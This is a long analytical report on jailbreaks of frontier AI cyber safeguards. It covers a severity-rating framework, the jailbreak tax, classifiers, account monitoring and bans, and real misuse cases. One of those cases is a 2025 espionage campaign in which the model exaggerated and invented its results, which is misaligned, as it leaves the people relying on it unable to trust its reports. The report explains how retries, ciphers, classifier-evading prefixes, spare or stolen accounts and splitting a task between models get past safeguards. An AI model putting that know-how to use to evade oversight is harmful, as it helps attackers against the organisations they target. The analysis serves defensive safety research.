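In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to provide a common way to measure the severity of attempts to bypass cyber safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

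The Forum's framework also has four scores, each from 0 to 3, and measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain if the attacker could buy an equally good attack on the black market. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through ordinary platform policies and security ratings.

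The top score for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that makes the model about as capable at cyberattacks as one without safeguards, which is close to the definition of closing the gap. The top score for scope is easier to reach, because the jailbreak only has to work, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing malware. Such a jailbreak could still fail on much of what Mythos does for its vetted users, so top scores on both would not quite establish the third premise.

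The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework's release shows that Anthropic's competitors are interested in a shared scale, but it doesn't yet show that they will use one to make decisions.

The main criticism is that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate the results. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, raise this objection although they support the CJS scale. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Standards also differ so much that one company may have little interest in a finding that another considers very serious.

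This problem is made worse by the rule that scoring ends if a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain. A developer can't lower a calculated level, but it can decide that there was no gain, and then no other factor counts. Outsiders can often check whether other tools could have done the same, but only if they know what the jailbreak produced.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and that independent experts hear appeals. A company could overrule such an expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Eventually, they want a separate organisation to receive and grade reports, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. Gleave has some stake in the outcome because his organisation tests models for developers, but the conflict of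 interest he describes is real.

Anthropic's reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 partly answers the objection. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies. So a researcher who thinks Anthropic has graded a jailbreak too leniently can eventually make the case in public. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks is more restrictive, and participants need the company's consent to disclose even the weaknesses it has fixed.

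Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a wider complaint, that the scale is part of Anthropic's attempt to write rules the whole industry may have to follow. Moving the work to the Forum gives the scale more authors, but most of them are companies that would also grade themselves.

### Why long tasks are harder

Breadth matters most in attacks with many steps, because the attacker needs help with every step that they can't do alone. A simple calculation illustrates the difficulty, using invented figures rather than measurements of Fable. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and each gets past the classifier with probability 0.92, regardless of what happened to the others. The chance that all of them get past is

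0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19

so a technique that works on 92% of single questions completes the attack only about 19% of the time. If each step passes with probability 0.99, the attack succeeds about 82% of the time. A classifier that catches 8% of steps instead of 1% looks nearly useless when tested on single questions, but it stops most of the long attacks. At FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, the chance of completing 20 steps is about 0.3%, so under these assumptions a jailbreak could count as universal and still almost never get through a long attack.

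Anthropic's ExploitBench runs provide a rough, real comparison for attackers who don't disguise what they are doing. The safeguards took 27 turns on average to flag these runs. If the chance of a flag were the same on every turn, about 96% of turns would pass unflagged, and an attacker would get through 20 turns about 47% of the time and 100 turns about 2% of the time.

However, the steps of a real attack are not independent, which often helps the attacker. A disguise that fools a classifier once will tend to fool it again. In the extreme case, a technique might pass every step on 92% of targets and no steps on the rest. It would still succeed on 92% of single questions, and also on 92% of whole attacks.

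Attackers also retry blocked steps. If the attacker in the example can retry each one once, with the same chance of success, the probability of passing a step rises to 0.9936 and the probability of completing the attack rises from 19% to about 88%. With unlimited retries, the attacker would always finish, after fewer than two blocks on average. These figures assume that the attacker can return to the point just before a block and that the developer doesn't react to the blocks. How much a long task helps the defender therefore depends heavily on what happens after the classifier blocks a step.

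Other departures from independence help the defender. For example, a narrow jailbreak may always work for 18 of the 20 steps and never for the other two. It would succeed on 90% of single questions but never on a complete attack, however often the attacker retried. The attacker would have to do those two steps without the jailbreak. A classifier that reads the whole conversation also has more evidence of the plan as the attack proceeds, so later steps may be harder to disguise.

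Single-question tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model may refuse a direct request and then give the same help after the user has gradually changed the context. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that a November 2026 Anthropic paper called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

The best public evidence on how these effects balance out is the UK AI Security Institute's test of Fable 5. The institute quickly got single answers from the model but found no reliable way to get it through a long attack. Mythos offers its vetted users much more than that, so the third premise was false for the best jailbreak the institute had when Fable 5 launched. The test can't show whether another week would have been enough to find a jailbreak that made the premise true.

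## How much skill a jailbroken model keeps

The fourth premise is that the model keeps its skill after a jailbreak. An attacker who gets past Fable's safeguards gains little if the model writes exploits that don't run. Some loss seems likely, because many jailbreaks make the model do extra work, such as decoding a disguised question or following pages of false instructions, while it solves the attacker's problem.

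This loss, the jailbreak tax, is hard to measure because answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work. Even an expert can't tell how much worse the jailbreak made the instructions without also seeing what the same model would have written if nothing had stopped it from answering.

### Measuring the loss with harmless questions

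Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They measured how many questions a model normally got right, made the model refuse those questions, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. They defined the jailbreak tax as

(baseline accuracy − accuracy under a successful jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right and 72% under a jailbreak, the tax is 18/90, or 20%. The formula leaves out questions the model still refuses, so it measures only how good the answers are when the jailbreak works. This is useful to know separately because an attacker can see a refusal and try again, but may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

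The questions were 1,000 multiple-choice items on biology, 1,000 grade-school maths problems and a set of harder competition problems. Nikolić and colleagues made the models refuse them in three ways:

- They gave the model an instruction to refuse the subject, which the jailbreaks were not allowed to change.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals.
- They reworded maths problems to sound criminal, so that a problem about apples became one about bombs. This set off the refusal training the model already had.

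The third method could have made the problems harder as well as more sinister, so the researchers also rewrote each problem with harmless but equally odd subjects, such as unicorns. They kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

Researchers tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The jailbroken models lost anywhere from almost none to 92% of their normal accuracy. The largest losses came from jailbreaks that used a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target model answered. One of these cut the middle-sized Llama's accuracy on grade-school math problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, rewriting got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss was 26%.

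One model could calculate a carrier's earnings from ordinary cargo but refused the same problem when the cargo was smuggled drugs. Under a jailbreak, it explained its answer in detail but misapplied some pay rises. It gave 7 kilograms instead of 20, an error readers could find only by checking the arithmetic.

Other jailbreaks preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy, including fine-tuning the refusals away and filling the prompt with examples of a model complying. The model therefore still had the skill, and the jailbreaks that lowered its accuracy did so by keeping it from using that skill. How often a jailbreak worked was also a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model lost.

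Two other findings would reassure a developer if they still held. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, lost about as much skill when jailbroken as the smaller ones, which suggested that better models would lose skill too. The loss was also not clearly larger on harder maths problems.

### Stronger models lose less

The first of those findings does not seem to hold for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, including participants in Anthropic's bounty programme and the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Nineteen of the 28 disguised the question with a cipher.

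The researchers used five multiple-choice tests of biology and related science. They worded each question ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak, since a determined attacker would look for the wording that worked best. They measured the baseline the same way, without a jailbreak. They tested Opus 4.6 both normally and at maximum thinking effort.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The table gives the average scores and the losses calculated from them.

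| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT, text questions only (practical virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
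| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning work with DNA) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

Nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% loss comes from CloningScenarios. Without that test, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 3.5%. The questions in CloningScenarios are long, so disguising one can make it much longer, and the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens. The 7.7% figure is probably too high for an attacker with a short question, and it may be too low for one who has to disguise a long document or a large piece of code.

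The models in between fit this pattern. By the same calculation, Sonnet 4 lost about 24%, Sonnet 4.5 about 19%, Opus 4.5 about 12%, and Opus 4.6 at its normal setting about 11%. A jailbroken model tended to perform roughly as well as a model one or two steps weaker. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

All of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose safeguards would have looked better if they had found a large jailbreak tax. They found a small one, which makes the result more credible in one respect. The researchers advise developers not to count on a loss of skill when arguing that a model is safe to release. However, they tested only Claude models, and no other group seems to have replicated the result yet.

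### Why some jailbreaks cost more than others

The weaker models often failed at decoding the question, before they got to the biology. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found that accuracy rose with how well the model had decoded the question, with a correlation of 0.79. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that left the question readable mostly reduced accuracy by less than 10% on every model more capable than Haiku 4.5.

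Models also lost more skill under longer jailbreaks. The number of tokens a jailbreak added correlated strongly with the loss (rank correlation 0.69), and the correlation held when ciphers and other jailbreaks were analyzed separately. The loss had no clear relation to how unusual the text was.

Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tests that require reasoning than on tests of recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a test needs by comparing the models' scores when they could think first with their scores when they had to answer immediately. Thinking added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but only about one on WMDP Bio. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The researchers call this pattern suggestive, because they had only five tests, which also differ in subject and length. They tentatively propose that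 decoding and reasoning compete for the same capacity, and that small mistakes then build up. If they're right, a jailbreak should reduce a model's ability to write an exploit more than its ability to answer a question about one.

Different jailbreaks probably account for much of the difference between these results and those of 2025. The rewriting attacks that reduced models' performance the most in 2025 are not among the 28 jailbreaks. Most of the 28 are ciphers, which better models read more accurately. But a rewritten question that obscures an important detail may mislead a large model as easily as a small one.

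The two groups also counted refusals differently. Nikolić and colleagues ignored them, while Zhu and colleagues divided the correct answers by all the questions, so a refusal or a failure to decode counted as a wrong answer. The second method would tend to make losses look larger, so it can't explain why the newer losses are smaller.

### Jailbreaks that also evade the classifiers

The 7.7% average covers 28 jailbreaks, most of which would be useless against Fable because they don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The gap between the public and limited-access versions depends on how much skill the model loses under the jailbreaks that do get past them.

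Zhu and colleagues tried each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier on 52% to 92% of the requests, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. A jailbreak built on false instructions evaded it on 84% of the requests on two of the models and lowered accuracy by 10% to 14%. If these had been the best jailbreaks available, an attacker would have had to accept a noticeably less skilled model to avoid being blocked.

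Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, largely removed that trade-off. It evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of the requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on all three models, and by about 2% on Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. The attack searches for text to place in front of a question that makes the classifier misclassify it. The question stays readable, which is probably why the model can ignore the added text and answer normally. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier more thoroughly didn't reduce accuracy any further.

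This is strong evidence that a jailbreak can evade a classifier without making the model less capable, but weaker evidence about hacking with Fable. The 92% rate comes from only 25 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 98%. The researchers measured evasion on harmful requests and skill on harmless ones, so they did not show that the same answers were both unblocked and correct. They also used biology classifiers. Trajectory Labs tried the same technique against Fable 5's cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

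### Long tasks

Serious hacking usually takes many steps, unlike the five multiple-choice tests, so Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of agentic work, in which a model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked on 30 open-ended biology tasks, searching the web and handing parts of the work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks. The same model lost only 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice tests.

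Losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, so the average describes few of them well. The researchers used a version of the model without safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the loss.

A real attacker's loss may also differ from the 40% figure. Left to itself, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text, which a classifier would detect. The researchers told it to stay in cipher throughout, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, so a real attack of this kind would probably have failed. An attacker who kept everything disguised might lose more than 40%, and one with a better method might lose much less. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also reduced performance far more here than on single questions, but the researchers blame a part of their setup that distracted the agent from its task, and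 they expect a real attacker would adjust it.

In older tests, other models kept more of their skill when jailbroken. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of malicious tasks for AI agents, includes a test with a simple jailbreak. On the tasks it didn't refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on similar harmless tasks, a relative loss of about 0.1%. GPT-4o scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9%, a relative loss of about 6%. Nikolić and colleagues point out that the test used only one jailbreak and that another language model graded some of the work.

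The two results are easier to reconcile if jailbroken models lose skill mostly because the task has been disguised. The jailbreak in *AgentHarm* presumably had to overcome only the models' refusals, so it could leave the task in plain language. Someone attacking Fable also has to hide the task from the classifiers, possibly for hours. Classifiers may therefore make some jailbreaks less useful even when they fail to block them.

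Small losses of skill add up over a long task, as do small chances of being blocked. If a jailbreak makes a model 2% less likely to get each of 20 steps right, the model becomes about a third less likely to finish the task, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

The fourth premise is therefore close to true for short questions to a strong model. It is still uncertain for long hacking tasks because the only recent agentic test is small, covers biology, and used jailbreaks that nobody had properly adapted to its tasks.

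### Answers that only look useful

Testing a jailbroken model with harmless questions can't reveal every way its answers to harmful ones may be worse. A model may seem to cooperate with a harmful request but put deliberate errors in its answer, which it would have no reason to do when asked about ordinary biology.

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 deceptive answers that models had given instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. The researchers' own method divides an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, and then checks whether the steps are in a workable order. It still counted 42% as successes, though nobody had confirmed that every answer was wrong.

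They then rechecked samples of answers that earlier graders had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of four public benchmarks, they reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid. Some of the models may not have known the right answer, so these figures don't measure the jailbreak tax. But they are a good reason to doubt claims about jailbreaks that are based on how an answer reads. An exploit is easier to judge, because anyone with a copy of the target software can run it.

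### How much of the gap a jailbreak recovers

The jailbreak tax compares a jailbroken model with the same model working normally. To find out how far a jailbreak closes the gap between two versions, one also has to know how good the public version is without it. A simple measure, which is new here and comes from neither of the papers on the tax, is the recovered share of the gap:

(J − R) / (S − R)

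*S* is the limited-access version's score, *R* is the public version's score with its safeguards working, and *J* is the public version's score under a jailbreak. The share is 0 if the jailbreak gains the attacker nothing and 1 if it gives them everything the limited-access version can do.

On the Firefox 147 test, *S* is 88.4, the score of Mythos 5. Since Anthropic found Fable 5 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, 8.8 is a reasonable value for *R*. With a tax of 7.7%, *J* is 88.4 × 0.923, or 81.6, and the recovered share is

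(81.6 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8) ≈ 91%

A heavy tax of 40% lowers *J* to 53.0. The attacker would still get about 56% of the gap, because Opus 4.8 does so badly on this test.

The same calculation gives very different results on the other cyber tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share recovered, 2% tax | Share recovered, 7.7% tax | Share recovered, 40% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 (working exploits) | 88.4% | 8.8% | 98% | 91% | 56% |
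| ExploitBench (milestones) | 10.75 | 5.56 | 96% | 84% | 17% |
| OSS-Fuzz (a way to write to memory) | 32.4% | 18.2% | 95% | 82% | 9% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 71% | Below zero | Far below zero |

A share below zero means the attacker would do better with Opus 4.8 than with a jailbroken Fable. This happens on CyberGym once the tax passes about 7%, because the two models are so close before the tax, but on Firefox 147 only once it passes 90%. A jailbreak is therefore most useful for writing exploits, where the gap is widest, and may be pointless for reproducing known flaws.

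These figures show how the measure works and are not estimates for Fable. The losses of skill were measured on Opus 4.6 with biology questions and tasks, and nobody has published the loss for a jailbroken Fable writing exploits. That loss could be smaller because Fable is a stronger model, or larger because exploits take long chains of reasoning. The scores date from June 2026, before Mythos 5.1 came out.

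The recovered share also depends on the choice of *R*. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so an attacker may not get its full score without a second jailbreak. If the attacker would otherwise get nothing, *R* is zero and the recovered share is one minus the tax, or about 92% and 60% for the two main examples. On CyberGym, setting *R* to zero would raise the share at a 7.7% tax from below zero to 92%.

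Attackers can also make up for lost skill by trying again. At a 40% jailbreak tax, each attempt at the Firefox task would succeed 53% of the time, and three independent attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 90% of the time, slightly more often than Mythos 5 does in a single attempt. Attempts at the same flaw probably tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, and each attempt gives the classifiers another chance to detect the attack. But the attacker can run the code to see whether it works, while someone who has asked for a laboratory procedure may need weeks and a laboratory to find out that one step was wrong, so the same tax would hinder them far more.

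## How long a working jailbreak lasts

The fifth premise is that the attacker keeps access long enough to use it. A vetted user of Mythos keeps the same permissions unless Anthropic withdraws them. Someone with a jailbreak of Fable can lose access if Anthropic bans their account, which stops them until they get another one, or if it changes the safeguards so that the technique fails for everybody. A technique may therefore keep working after many of the accounts that used it have been banned.

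There is little direct evidence about Fable. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, says the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, so there is no known case from which to measure how long one would last. Most of the evidence comes from attackers who misused weaker models.

### What happens after a bypass

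A classifier screens a conversation while it is happening, but later checks need stored records. Before June 2026, some business customers used Claude under "zero data retention", which left no conversations to check. The 30-day retention rule ended this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look harmless until it is viewed with the others. The same is true of the individual steps in espionage and extortion campaigns.

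Automated systems search the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation, but only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log they can't alter. The systems delete the data after 30 days unless they have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it, so if an attacker spreads the work over several months, only the most recent 30 days of it may still be on record.

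| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of stored conversations | Repeated attempts, and tasks split across many requests | An attack that ends before anyone looks, or accounts that nobody connects |
| Account bans | Further use of a known attacker's account | The same attacker with a new account or a stolen one |
| Bounty programmes | Techniques that outsiders find and choose to report | Techniques that criminals keep to themselves |
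| Retrained classifiers | A known technique and close variations, for all users | Techniques unlike the training examples |

None of these layers takes back help that the model has already given.

The retention rule was unpopular with banks, hospitals and other customers that handle confidential data, and in September Anthropic offered them an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still search for misuse across sessions and accounts, but they send their flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced similar customer-held storage in August.

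This should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's login details, because the customer wants to know about the theft. It protects less well against misuse by the people who review the flags. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can also use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The classifiers still run on that traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. But a thief using such a customer's account would presumably leave no stored conversations to review, and Anthropic says stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring.

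Anthropic bans accounts for hacking fairly often. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. Monitoring therefore catches many people, but the count doesn't show how many it misses or how much the people it caught had already done.

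Guru and colleagues also found that the most dangerous attackers can look ordinary. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. A Chinese espionage group with the highest possible risk score used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its software chained the steps together with little human help. A monitoring system that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the group far too low, and Anthropic says it is now developing ways to detect the chaining.

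### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

Monitoring works best against people who are still searching for a jailbreak, because they fail so often. Anthropic's paid testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, and they had permission to keep trying. A criminal would have to make the same attempts without losing too many accounts.

Someone who copies a published jailbreak avoids most of this work. Suppose finding one takes 30 hours, as that high-risk jailbreak did, and using it takes 10 minutes, as the UK AI Security Institute's public attack on an older model did. One person who finds the jailbreak and uses it once needs just over 30 hours. If 200 people each use it once, the average falls to 19 minutes per person. The copiers also make fewer failed attempts, so their accounts look less suspicious.

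When attackers publish a jailbreak, the developer can read the same post and train its classifiers on it. A secret technique probably lasts longer, but its finder bears the whole cost. A private sale would spread the cost while keeping the technique hidden. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned of a black market if researchers have no well-paid, legitimate way to report jailbreaks.

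Updating the classifiers makes a jailbreak harder to reuse but doesn't necessarily stop it. Trajectory Labs, for example, needed five days to adapt its older method to Fable 5's launch safeguards.

### Patching a jailbreak and patching software

Software companies have long asked outsiders to report security flaws privately, wait for a fix and then publish. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes this approach as effective for ordinary software, but finds that AI companies differ widely in whether they accept reports of weaknesses specific to AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute think bounties for jailbreaks could help in much the same way.

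The repairs are less dependable, however. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised two investigations of OpenAI's products that illustrate the difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The AI Security Institute tested the biology safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and found more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers over repeated rounds of testing.

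To block a jailbreak, the developer adds examples of it to the classifier's training data and hopes the classifier learns a pattern that also covers variations, without blocking many more honest requests. The developer can't change the faulty lines of code and confirm that the attack no longer works, as a programmer usually can with ordinary software. A repair to a hosted model does reach every user at once, though, without millions of people having to install it.

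Developers disagree about how quickly they can repair a jailbreak. Google thinks disclosure programmes are not the right solution, because such repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic added an extra classifier in June 2026, within weeks of Fable 5's launch. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on known techniques, but Google's caution is more convincing about techniques that nobody has reported yet.

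Some repairs do resemble software patches because they remove a feature. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts (accounts that connect a customer's own software to Claude) from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking. This closed a public method of distillation. Existing accounts could still make such edits for the time being because the change would break some customers' software.

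A developer also has to act on the reports it receives. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. If nobody reads such reports, a jailbreak may work for as long as the model is available.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case involves the Chinese espionage group mentioned above, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with an AI agent. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and their software split each attack into small jobs that looked like routine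 technical work.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In these, Claude mapped internal networks, collected login details and copied data from private systems. It did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

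Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. It investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so some may have stayed open for part of that time. Its report gives no start date, so it is unknown how long the group was active before detection.

Even a short delay would have mattered. In one example from Anthropic, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, write an exploit and break in. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents. An attacker who did one right after the other could finish within about ten hours.

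Banning the accounts couldn't undo the intrusions. The group's software recorded each attack's progress outside Claude, and Claude wrote notes that let another operator resume after an interruption. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to the victims' networks. Those teams could presumably have carried on by hand or with a different model.

The jailbreak lasted long enough for intrusions to succeed against a few targets, though most attempts seem to have failed. This is good evidence both that monitoring can detect a campaign whose individual requests look innocent and that detection can come too late to stop every intrusion. It is weaker evidence about Fable, because Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after the attack and introduced the 30-day rule nine months later.

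### Stolen accounts and unauthorised access

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which is encouraging. But it can only report what it detected, and Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August.

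Several attackers kept their access by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use its Claude account. People linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. The hacker pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14.

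An attacker with a stolen key skips the account checks, and a ban takes away only one key out of perhaps many. The key doesn't get the attacker past Fable's classifiers, so it makes the fifth premise easier to meet but not the second.

A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model directly, and Anthropic says all of them failed. The criminal also used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

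In April 2026, a less determined group apparently did better, reaching Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group's members, who shared a private Discord chat, got in through a contractor's systems by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg reported that one member worked for a contractor and that the group used information from an earlier data leak, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly still had access about two weeks after the announcement but had not used the model for attacks.

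Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, but this statement did not confirm the whole story. If the reports are accurate, these users used the limited-access model itself for about two weeks without a jailbreak. Their harmless use may be one reason nobody stopped them sooner. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

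### When one success is enough

The most serious objection to relying on monitoring is that an attacker may need only one success. Once a model has written a working exploit, the attacker keeps it even after being banned. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a related worry that AI can find and exploit flaws too quickly for defenders to respond.

The cases from 2026 partly support this objection. The political hacker used Claude to develop and debug a new exploit for WordPress, the website software, in a single session, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. One ShinyHunters intrusion went from a developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The objection is also strongest for writing exploits, where Mythos has its largest lead over Opus 4.8. An attacker could briefly use a jailbroken Fable to write the exploit and use a weaker model for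 everything else.

The usual reply is that a serious attack needs many steps besides the exploit. Anthropic argues that AI is more dangerous when it speeds up the whole attack than when it only writes exploits. Most of the attacks Anthropic describes began with familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. Attackers who want a steady supply of exploits also need lasting access to the model. One Chinese-speaking group ran a continuous process that found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in a month. A ban would have interrupted that work, but the group would have kept what it had already found.

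The longer an attack takes, the less likely the attacker is to finish before being banned. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance each day of detecting and banning an active account. An attacker with one account then finishes a task of *n* days with probability 0.9ⁿ. The last column gives the probability for an attacker with three unconnected accounts who can switch to the next without losing any work.

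| Length of the attack | One account | Three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 100% |
| 10 days | 35% | 93% |
| 30 days | 4% | 41% |

The 10% figure is invented, and the real chance probably rises as the evidence builds up. But the pattern suggests that bans do little against a one-day task and are much less reliable against longer attacks when the attacker has spare accounts and keeps good notes, as GTG-1002 did. To stop such an attacker, the developer has to link the accounts or repair the safeguard.

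The fifth premise is therefore probably true for someone who already has a working jailbreak and wants one exploit, but doubtful for someone who needs weeks of help from Fable. An attacker who doesn't yet have a jailbreak also needs time to find one.

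## Reaching the same result without a jailbreak

An attacker may not need to get past Fable's classifiers. They may be able to combine Fable's answers to harmless requests into something harmful, or use those answers to train a model that has no safeguards. They can also wait for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. In each case, the gap between the public and limited-access versions shrinks even though every safeguard works as intended.

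### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Many malicious tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult part to a strong model with safeguards and the easy part to a weak model that wouldn't refuse it. One of their tasks was to write a working program with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus refused, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, was rarely capable enough. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then added the hole, the pair succeeded on 43% of 300 examples. Neither model succeeded on more than about 3% alone.

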